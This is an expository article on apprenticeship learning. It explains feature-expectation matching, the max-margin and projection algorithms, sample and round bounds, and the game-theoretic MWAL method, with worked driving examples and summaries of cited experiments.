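# Apprenticeship learning: guarantees of matching an expert when the reward is unknown

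## What does it mean to do as well as an expert on an unknown reward?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program learns to maximize a numerical reward that its designer has written down. Apprenticeship learning aims to guarantee that the program earns nearly as much reward as the expert does, even though the program is never told what the reward is.

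Driving is the usual example. A competent driver keeps a safe distance, holds a reasonable speed, avoids pedestrians and does not change lanes too often, but few drivers could say how much speed they would give up for a given amount of safety. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They noted that the goal might be as simple as personal happiness in English, but a program needs it as a function of the situation on the road. Engineers often adjusted a hand-written reward until the behavior looked right, whereas people teach a young adult to drive by showing them how.

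### States, policies and value

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's lane and the positions of nearby cars. An *action* is something the driver can do in a state, such as steering left. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the chance of starting in each state, the chance of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state (or for each action in each state). "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

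A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *mixed policy* randomly picks one of several policies at the start of a run and follows it throughout. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. Tasks with a fixed number of steps often don't use discounting. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, after any discounting.

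The *expert* is the person or system whose behavior the learner observes. A *demonstration* is a recording of one of the expert's runs, usually as a sequence of states and actions. The learner, called the *apprentice*, has the demonstrations and, in some settings, a full description of the MDP except for the reward. The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximize some reward.

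They also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the weights, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s). Averages of sums are sums of averages, so the weights come out in front:

V(π) = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature when the car follows policy π. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for any weights, even if they choose different actions.

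### A driver with two concerns

Suppose driving has two features, speed and safety, and each policy's feature expectations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The apprentice has three policies available and knows only that the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Value with equal weights | Smallest margin over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.3 |
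| Careful | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.2 |
| Clumsy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.4 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. The expert's value is 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 for every w. Fast's value is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w, which rises from 0.2 when only safety counts to 0.9 when only speed counts. Careful's value is 0.9 − 0.6w, which falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over the same range.

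Fast beats the expert when w is above 3/7, and Careful does when w is below 2/3. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two policies beats the expert for every weighting, but which one depends on w, and the apprentice is not given w.

### The guarantee and its worst case

The *apprenticeship guarantee* compares the two values under the true reward:

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − ε

The error ε is a small number fixed in advance. Demonstrations are a random sample of the expert's behavior, and an unlucky sample can mislead any learner, so a full guarantee usually includes a probability. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, require the inequality to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

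The guarantee only compares the apprentice with the expert, who may perform poorly. If Clumsy had supplied the demonstrations, Fast and Careful would both meet the guarantee under every weighting. Some work uses a stricter standard. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the apprentice must come within ε of the best possible policy, however good or bad the expert was.

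The apprentice cannot check the inequality directly, since both sides depend on a reward it never sees. What it can do is prepare for every reward that might be the true one. Call that set the *reward class*, and write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward r. The worst-case objective is:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all r in the reward class, of V(π, r) − V(expert, r)

*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) states this form with costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs.

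A guarantee for the worst reward in the class also holds for the true reward, so the apprentice doesn't need to know which reward is the true one. Suppose the apprentice finds a policy whose smallest margin over the expert is −ε. Its margin is then at least −ε on every reward in the class, including the true one, which is in the class by assumption.

In the driving example, value changes linearly as weight moves from one feature to the other, so the minimum occurs when all the weight is on one feature. For Fast that feature is safety, where it trails the expert by 0.3, and for Careful it is speed, where it trails by 0.2. Careful is therefore the best of the three, but none of them meets the guarantee on its own for an ε below 0.2.

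The worst reward depends on the policy. An apprentice that considered only Fast's worst case, which puts all weight on safety, would switch to Careful, whose worst case puts all weight on speed. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore arrive at a single problem in which the policy and the worst cost are chosen against each other.

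The best worst-case margin also depends on which policies the apprentice can represent. If the expert's policy is among them, the best worst-case margin cannot be negative, because that policy has a margin of zero under every reward. This is one use of *realizability*, the assumption that the learner's class of policies (or rewards) contains the expert's policy (or the true reward). Without it, the best worst-case margin may be negative, as it is for the three policies here.

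### Why the reward class has to be restricted

The apprentice must do at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class, so enlarging the class can make the task much harder. Ho and colleagues show that when weights may be negative as well as positive, and the weight vector's length is at most 1, the worst-case shortfall equals the straight-line distance between the apprentice's feature expectations and the expert's. The shortfall is zero only if the feature expectations match exactly, because if the apprentice scores higher than the expert on any feature, some reward in the class penalizes that feature.

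In the driving example, Fast and Clumsy both lie at distance 0.5 from the expert, so they count as equally bad under this class of rewards. But Clumsy is worse than Fast on both features, and any sensible passenger would prefer Fast. They tie because the class includes rewards for driving slowly and dangerously. An apprentice that knows speed and safety are both good can use that information by restricting the weights to be non-negative.

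If the reward could be any function, demonstrations could not guarantee that the apprentice does as well as the expert. Suppose the expert would turn left at a junction that appears in no demonstration. One possible reward function gives credit only for turning left there. To match the expert under that reward, the apprentice would have to turn left, but it could not learn this from the demonstrations.

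An apprentice can use knowledge of the expert in place of knowledge of the reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two assumptions for one-step problems, in which the learner sees a question and gives an answer. The reward-class assumption is that the true reward belongs to a known, limited class, while the expert may behave in any way. The demonstrator-class assumption instead places the expert's policy in a known, limited class and allows any reward. Under this second assumption, the apprentice can aim to reproduce the expert's behavior, including at the junction, because the limited class lets it generalize from the junctions it has seen.

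If the class of rewards leaves out the true one, the apprentice is no longer guaranteed to do as well as the expert, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out. Abbeel and Ng show that a weaker guarantee remains. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by some residual, the extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest residual. For example, if the features omit comfort, the extra shortfall is small when the driver cares only slightly about it, but the bound is probably too loose to be useful when comfort is half of what the driver cares about.

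Viano and colleagues prove that a reward class containing the true reward is in general not enough for efficient learning in tasks with more than one step, where the apprentice does not know how the environment responds to its actions. A policy that does as well as the expert on the worst reward in the class still does as well on the true one, but the apprentice may not be able to find such a policy efficiently.

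### Copying actions, recovering the reward, matching value

Learning from an expert can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them easily.

One goal is to copy the expert's actions. The standard method is *behavior cloning*, which uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict what the expert did in each state. For language models, the same procedure is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). A perfect copy has the same value as the expert under every reward, so copying needs no reward class. But copies are rarely perfect, and small errors can lead the apprentice into states the expert never visited.

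Another goal is to recover the expert's reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the observed behavior. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but have no basis for choosing a turn at one the expert never reached. An inferred preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs would still apply there. However, many rewards explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, since every policy is then optimal.

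The apprenticeship guarantee concerns only the remaining goal, matching the expert's value. This can be much easier than copying the expert. If two lanes are equally good and the expert picks between them by habit, a copier has to learn how often the expert takes each, while an apprentice that only needs to match value can take either. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme example in which the reward counts every answer as correct. Matching the expert's value then requires no data, but if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations is enough to match the expert's distribution of answers, because the expert's habits on unseen questions could be anything.

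Matching the expert's value does not require the true reward either. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm infers a reward in its inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) step, but that reward may be wrong. The algorithm's guarantee depends on approximately matching the expert's feature expectations.

The term "apprenticeship learning" has both a broad and a narrow sense. Abbeel and Ng list "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as other names for it, and many authors still use it for any method that learns a policy from an expert. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, describes the setting as recovering a policy from demonstrations. Ho and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for finding a policy that performs at least as well as the expert on an unknown cost. This section uses the narrow sense, but allows the small error ε.

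### Judgments in place of demonstrations

Demonstrations are not the only evidence about an unknown reward. In a *preference comparison*, a person looks at two behaviors and says which is better, without having to perform the task. The usual model of such judgments is the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of behaviors A and B, then:

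P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

If two trips have equal total reward, the passenger prefers each with probability one half, and the probability of preferring the higher-reward trip approaches 1 as the difference grows. Suppose a passenger cares only about speed, and one trip scores 0.9 and another 0.3, the averages for Fast and Careful. The passenger then prefers the faster trip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change this probability, so these comparisons can be used to infer differences in reward but not its absolute level.

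According to *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, early preference-based methods typically fitted a reward model to human judgments under this formula and then trained a policy on it, while more recent ones train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines demonstrations with comparisons. It first uses the demonstrations to narrow the search, and an expert then compares pairs of the learner's runs.

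## How can an apprentice match the expert without learning the reward?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on the fact that policies with equal feature expectations have equal value, whatever weights the reward gives the features. If the features are speed and safety, the apprentice looks for a policy about as fast and safe as the expert's, so it need not work out how much safety the expert would give up for more speed.

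### From close features to close value

The apprentice starts with the expert's demonstrations, k known features that each lie between 0 and 1, and every part of the MDP except its reward. It also needs a *planner*, any procedure that finds the best policy for a given reward. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the reward weights w to add up to at most 1, so the reward always lies between −1 and 1.

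The apprentice estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by adding up the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging the totals. A recording has to stop at some point, but discounting keeps the contribution of the missing steps small. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps can add at most 0.1 to a feature's total.

Now suppose the apprentice finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a straight-line distance ε of the expert's. Then:

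|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ‖x‖₂ is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The equality holds because the reward is linear in the features. The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The last step holds because w has length at most 1, since a vector is never longer than the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

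The argument depends only on the length of w, so it holds for every allowed weighting. The apprentice therefore needs only a policy whose point in feature space lies within ε of the expert's.

There may be no single policy that close, but a mixed policy can be. If the apprentice follows Fast with probability λ and Careful otherwise, its feature expectations are λ μ(Fast) + (1 − λ) μ(Careful), a point on the line between the two. With more policies, mixing can reach every point in the shape they span, called their *convex hull*.

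### The max-margin method

Abbeel and Ng gave two ways of finding such a mix. The *max-margin* method goes as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Run the planner with those weights as the reward, compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

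In symbols, step 2 computes

t = max over w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over j of w · (μ_E − μ_j)

where μ_j belongs to the j-th policy on the list. This is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It guesses a reward that the expert might be maximizing, on the grounds that the expert does better on it than all the alternatives found so far. The planner then produces a policy that does at least as well as the expert on the guessed reward, so the same guess cannot separate the expert from the list again. Step 2 is a quadratic program, and it is the same calculation that a support vector machine performs when it looks for the widest gap between two groups of points.

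When the method stops, for every allowed weighting at least one policy on the list does at most ε worse than the expert, though which one depends on the weights. A person can then choose a policy from the list without having to examine more than k + 1 of them, because any point in the convex hull is a mix of at most k + 1 of the policies.

The apprentice can also choose a policy without human help by finding the point in the convex hull nearest to the expert and using the corresponding proportions as the probabilities of a mixed policy. This point lies within ε of the expert, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to the mixed policy under every weighting. An engineer who doesn't want a car to pick its driving style at random before each trip can convert the mix into an ordinary policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2008 theorem by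 Syed, Bowling and Schapire for this conversion. The converted policy chooses each action in each state as often as the mix does, with later visits counting for less, so it has the same feature expectations.

### The projection method, starting from Clumsy

The *projection* method needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single running mix, with feature expectations μ̄, and in each round it does three things:

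- It takes w = μ_E − μ̄ as the guessed reward.
- It runs the planner on that reward, which gives a policy with feature expectations μ_new.
- It moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ_new, stopping at the point on the line nearest to the expert.

The point μ̄ moves a fraction λ = (μ_new − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂² of the way to μ_new, and λ is also the probability of the new policy in the new mix. The method stops when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E.

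In the driving example, the expert is at (0.5, 0.5) for speed and safety. Suppose the apprentice begins with Clumsy, at (0.2, 0.1), and the planner can choose among Fast, Careful and Clumsy.

| Round | Guessed reward (speed, safety) | Planner's choice | Fraction moved | Mix afterwards | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0.200, 0.100) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (0.300, 0.400) | Careful | 0.538 | (0.254, 0.531) | 0.248 |
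| 2 | (0.246, −0.031) | Fast | 0.321 | (0.461, 0.425) | 0.085 |
| 3 | (0.039, 0.075) | Careful | 0.118 | (0.442, 0.480) | 0.061 |

In round 1, the expert is ahead of Clumsy by 0.3 on speed and 0.4 on safety, so the weights are 0.3 and 0.4. Careful scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Fast scores 0.35, so the planner returns Careful. The mix then moves a little over halfway from Clumsy to Careful.

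The second guess puts a negative weight on safety because the mix is now slightly safer than the expert (0.531 against 0.5) and much slower. The passenger's possible weights are all non-negative, but the guessed reward is the correction the mix needs at that step, and it need not resemble anything the expert cares about.

After round 2, the mix follows Fast with probability 0.32, Careful with 0.37 and Clumsy with 0.31. If the true reward weights speed and safety equally, the mix has a value of 0.443, compared with the expert's 0.500. The shortfall can't exceed the distance of 0.085, and here it is 0.057.

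The max-margin method would make the same first two guesses and then finish, because the expert's point lies inside the triangle formed by the three policies. A mix of 4/11 Fast, 5/11 Careful and 2/11 Clumsy matches it exactly. The projection method keeps only its running mix, so it approaches that point gradually.

The exact match still uses Clumsy in 2 runs out of 11. A mix of one third Fast and two thirds Careful would be as fast as the expert and safer, but it is a worse match. For this reason, Syed and Schapire objected in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that an apprentice of this kind also does "almost as badly" as its expert.

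### How many rounds it takes

Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion.

Let d be the current distance. The planner's new policy is the best one for the reward μ_E − μ̄, so it scores at least as high on that reward as the expert does. Seen from μ̄, the new point therefore lies at least as far along the expert's direction as the expert itself. It may also lie off to one side, but only by a limited amount. Every feature expectation is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so all the points fit in a box whose diagonal is √k/(1 − γ). Call that length D. The least helpful new point is level with the expert and a distance D to the side, and the line towards it still passes within d · D/√(D² + d²) of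 the expert. As long as d is at least ε, each round thus multiplies the distance by at most

√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)

This factor is below 1, and the starting distance is at most D, so counting the multiplications needed to get from D down to ε gives the theorem. The max-margin method shrinks the distance at least as fast, since it picks the nearest point in a convex hull that contains the projected point. (The published lemma has k where the theorem needs √k. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, restate the proof with √k.)

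The factor is very close to 1 when ε is small, so the guaranteed progress is slow. With 64 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the proof's upper bound is about 56,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds in their driving experiment.

Zahavy and colleagues noticed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm (1956), which minimizes a convex function over a convex set. The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm from the bound, which lowers the figure of 56,000 to about 26,000. They also proposed a faster version that can take "away steps", which reduce the probability of a policy that makes the mix worse. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), but the bound also contains a constant that depends on the shape of the set of feature expectations and may make the bound large.

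In the driving example, an ordinary third round moves towards Careful and reduces the distance from 0.085 to 0.061. An away step instead cuts Clumsy's probability from 0.31 to 0.18, which reduces the distance to 0.017. In a 5 by 5 gridworld and a car simulator, Zahavy and colleagues found that the version with away steps converged clearly faster on average over ten runs.

### How many demonstrations are enough

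So far the apprentice knew μ_E exactly. In practice it has m demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng's second theorem gives a number that suffices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice's value is within ε of the expert's if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof splits the allowed error ε into two halves. The algorithm gets within ε/2 of the estimated feature expectations, and the estimate must be within ε/2 of the true ones. The estimate is close enough if each of the k features is off by at most ε/(2√k), because k errors of that size give a distance of ε/2.

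Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2τ²m) that the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than τ. Multiplying the feature totals by 1 − γ puts them between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies to each feature with τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of the k features is off by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the theorem.

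With 64 features, ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each rescaled feature average must be accurate to within 0.00625, and the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories.

Syed and Schapire prove a bound for their own algorithm without the factor k, and they believe the same analysis covers the projection method. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the error in value is never larger than the largest error in any one feature, so small errors in all 64 features do not add up. Their analysis divides ε by three, which multiplies the number of trajectories by nine, so their bound is smaller only when there are more than nine features. With 64 features, the bound is about 14,000 trajectories.

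### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 when the agent was inside the region, and a one in ten chance of carrying a positive reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, and 30% of attempts led to a random move instead. The expert was the optimal policy, and the discount factor was 0.99.

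When they gave both methods the exact μ_E, the two converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. They then varied the number of sampled expert trajectories from one to 100,000 and compared the apprentice with three simpler learners:

- One repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere.
- Another chose actions in each region with the frequencies that the expert had shown there.
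- The last always took the expert's most common action in the region.

The apprentice approached the expert's value after a few trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. The two region-based learners did better at first than the one that copied the expert state by state, but they never reached the expert's value, because a good route requires different actions in different parts of a region. When Abbeel and Ng gave the apprentice the locations of the rewarded regions, but not the sizes of the rewards, it needed even fewer trajectories.

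The comparison favored the apprentice in some ways. The apprentice had an exact model of how moves work and an exact planner, which the three simpler learners did not use, and its features could express the true reward exactly. Its score was also the value of the best policy on its list. An apprentice cannot identify that policy without access to the reward, so the score may be higher than the value of the mixed policy that the theorem covers.

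### Why a few demonstrations sufficed

By the theorem, about 100,000 trajectories are enough for a problem with 64 features at the accuracy above, though fewer may also be enough. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each feature total lies in a certain range, so it must cover features that swing from one end of the range to the other between runs. Most features vary much less. If the share of time that an expert spends in some region typically varies by 0.05 from run to run, then 100 trajectories bring the typical error of the average down to 0.005, which is below the required 0.00625. The proof also covers errors in all 64 features at once, in whatever combination causes the largest error in value under the true weights.

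Later work measured how loose such bounds are. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) used 200 random 9 by 9 gridworlds with eight features and chose the policy with the projection method. After one demonstration, Syed and Schapire's bound on the policy's loss was 142.59, which is uninformative because no policy in these worlds can lose more than 10. Brown and Niekum's own bound, based on the rewards that would make the demonstration likely, was 0.94 from the same demonstration. The older bound needed 23,146 demonstrations to get that low.

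*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar gap for Abbeel and Ng's own formula in small gridworlds. On a scale where 0 is an optimal policy and 1 is a random one, the formula requires 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.5 and 1,624,056 for a loss below 0.1. A Bayesian method brought the bound close to zero with five or six demonstrations in a 5 by 5 grid.

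The Bayesian limits are weaker guarantees, however. Brown and Niekum's limit of 0.94 holds for 95% of the plausible rewards instead of all of them, and it depends on a model of how reliably the demonstrator acts, which Abbeel and Ng's bound does not need. When Brown and Niekum's demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the model assumed much more reliable behavior, the limit often fell below the true loss.

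### Five driving styles from two minutes each

In the other experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could drive in any lane or off the road on either side. Five features recorded where the car was, and ten more recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Each demonstration lasted two minutes, or 1,200 samples.

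The researcher demonstrated five driving styles. "Nice" avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while "nasty" hit as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane and left the road to avoid cars, and "right lane nasty" drove beside the road and came back to hit them. "Middle lane" stayed in the middle and ignored other cars. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng inspected the policies and chose one for each style. The table gives some of the rescaled feature expectations as percentages, with the expert's figure first and the apprentice's second.

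| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

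Most of the figures are close, but the nasty apprentice spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the expert. The guarantee does not rule out this gap, because it applies to the mixed policy, not to a single policy that a person picks from the list.

The reward weights behind the chosen policies mostly looked sensible, though the theory doesn't guarantee this. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style, +0.234 for the nasty style, and 0.009, close to zero, for the driver who ignored other cars.

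Nobody had written down a true reward for any of these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not compute the value of either driver. Their evidence is the feature table and their own judgment that each apprentice reproduced its style. This supports the claim that the method can match features from a short demonstration, but it doesn't test whether these 15 features include everything a driver cares about.

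### What the apprentice has to know

The first requirement is a set of features that can express the reward. In principle, an engineer can always meet it by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, but both bounds grow with the number of features, k. The 128 by 128 grid with its four actions would then have 65,536 features, which would raise the number of trajectories given by the formula above from 100,000 to about 190 million.

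Neu and Szepesvári (2012) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the scale of each feature also matters. Suppose safety is recorded on a scale from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1. An apprentice within 0.05 of the expert on recorded safety might then fall short by half of the full range. The theorem remains true because expressing the same reward now takes a safety weight ten times as large, which can exceed the limit on the weights. But someone who doesn't know the reward can't check whether it does.

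Neu and Szepesvári tested this in 10 by 10 gridworlds with five features, measuring how far the learned action probabilities were from the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method had an average error of 0.047 with the original features. The error rose to 0.070 when they replaced the features with random linear combinations that could still express the reward, and to 0.247 when they added noise to the features. Their own method, which adjusts a reward until its optimal policy imitates the expert's actions, stayed below 0.02 in all three cases. Its lower error was partly due to the choice of test, which measured imitation of actions, while the max-margin method is designed only to match the expert's value.

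Scale is a particular problem for events that are rare but important. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes, and ranked three policies by their largest difference from it in any feature. A policy that never hit anyone but preferred the right lane ranked last, behind one that tried to hit other cars. Even a terrible driver spends little time in collisions, so the difference in lane use was larger than the difference in collisions. If ε is small enough, the apprentice has to match the expert on collisions too, but with a larger ε it may match the expert's lane use without matching its safety.

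More recent methods try to learn the features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) trains them to distinguish many different behaviors, in the hope that the expert's reward is then a weighted sum of the features. The paper acknowledges that nothing can ensure this in general without privileged information, and it supports the assumption with experiments.

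The apprentice also has to solve a full planning problem in every round, for the reward the last step produced. Abbeel and Ng solved this problem exactly in the gridworld and solved a coarser version for driving. When the planner is only nearly optimal, ε² in Ambainis and Lim's bound on the number of rounds becomes ε² minus the planner's error, so a target of ε = 0.1 requires a planner error below 0.01. The time per round in their non-quantum version grows with the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. Zahavy and colleagues designed a version for an apprentice that can only estimate its own feature expectations by running a simulator. In that version, the number of simulated runs per round grows with the square of the round number.

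When the features can't express the whole reward, Abbeel and Ng give the extra loss as order ‖e‖∞, where e is the missing part and ‖e‖∞ is its largest size in any state. The missing part changes the reward by at most ‖e‖∞ at each step, so it changes any policy's value by at most ‖e‖∞/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it raises the expert's value and lowers the apprentice's by that amount, so the extra loss is 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ). The same term appears in Syed and Schapire's bound. With γ = 0.99 and features that miss at most 0.05 of the reward in any state, the apprentice could lose an extra 10 points of value, out of a maximum of 100.

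## Can the apprentice be guaranteed to beat the expert?

Syed and Schapire object that a feature-matching apprentice does almost as badly as its expert. This matters most when the expert is poor. With speed and safety weighted equally, an apprentice that matches Clumsy's demonstrations earns 0.15, even though its planner could find Careful, which earns 0.60. Their 2007 method keeps the lower limit on the apprentice's value and removes the upper one. It can guarantee that the apprentice beats the expert, but only if the apprentice knows which features are good and which are bad, and the expert is not optimal for any allowed weighting of them.

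### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game between two players. The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ, and an imaginary opponent picks the reward weights w, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. The apprentice tries to make its margin over the expert as large as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. The game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The largest margin that the apprentice can secure is the *game value*:

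v* = max over ψ of min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E)

This is the worst-case objective again, with non-negative weights as the reward class and mixed policies as the apprentice's options. In the driving example, the margins over the expert are:

| | Fast | Careful | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Safety | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

No single policy has a worst-case margin above −0.2. If the apprentice instead follows Fast with probability p and Careful otherwise, its margin is 0.6p − 0.2 on speed and 0.4 − 0.7p on safety. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 6/13. Both margins are then 1/13, or about 0.077. The margin under any allowed weighting is a weighted average of these two, so this mix beats the expert by 0.077 whatever the passenger's weights are. The mix that matches the expert exactly,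 which uses Clumsy in 2 runs out of 11, has a margin of zero under every weighting.

### Why the game value is never negative

In the formula for v*, the apprentice commits to a mixed policy first and the opponent replies with the worst weights for it. Moving first looks like a disadvantage, as it would be in rock-paper-scissors. But a player who only has to announce probabilities, such as one third for each move, loses nothing by announcing them. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* extends this to every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If both players can randomize, the order of play makes no difference:

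max over ψ of min over w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E) = min over w of max over ψ of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E)

On the right-hand side, the opponent commits to a reward first. The apprentice then knows the reward and can plan the best policy for it, which does at least as well as the expert. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, and neither is v*. This holds even if the expert randomizes its actions while the apprentice mixes only deterministic policies, because every MDP of this kind has a deterministic optimal policy.

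In the driving example, the theorem implies that two policies that each beat the expert under some weightings can be mixed into one that beats the expert under all weightings.

The same equation shows that v* is zero if the expert is optimal for at least one allowed weighting, since the opponent can choose that weighting and leave the apprentice nothing to gain. Otherwise the expert is suboptimal for every allowed weighting, so v* is positive and some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature at once. An expert who makes an unusual trade-off between speed and safety, but makes it perfectly, therefore cannot be beaten in this way.

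### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The game has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. For a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, the number of columns has almost 10,000 digits, so the apprentice cannot write the table down. Syed and Schapire instead adapt a method for playing large games repeatedly, which Freund and Schapire (1996) described in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. The adapted version is called *Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning* (MWAL). Its features lie between −1 and 1, and it runs for a number of rounds T fixed in advance:

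1. Set β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number slightly below 1, and give each of the k features a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Run the planner with these weights as the reward.
4. Compute the feature expectations μ of the policy it returns.
5. Give each feature i the score x_i = ((1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2) / 4.
6. Multiply the weight of feature i by β raised to the power x_i, and go back to step 2.
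7. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Step 5 only rescales the margins to lie between 0 and 1. Step 6 is the opponent's move. Because β is below 1, a feature with a high score loses more weight than one with a low score, so the reward shifts towards the features on which the latest policy did badly.

With T = 100 and two features, β is about 0.895. In round 1 the weights are equal and the planner returns Careful, which is 0.2 behind the expert on speed and 0.4 ahead on safety. The scores are 0.45 for speed and 0.60 for safety, so the weight on speed rises from 0.500 to 0.504. The planner returns Careful for the first ten rounds, until the weight on speed passes 7/13, where Fast becomes the better policy. After that the two policies alternate, though Careful is occasionally chosen twice in a row. After 100 rounds, the mixed policy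 chooses Fast with probability 0.42 and Careful with probability 0.58, and it beats the expert by 0.052 on speed and 0.106 on safety. Clumsy never appears because it isn't the best policy for any allowed reward.

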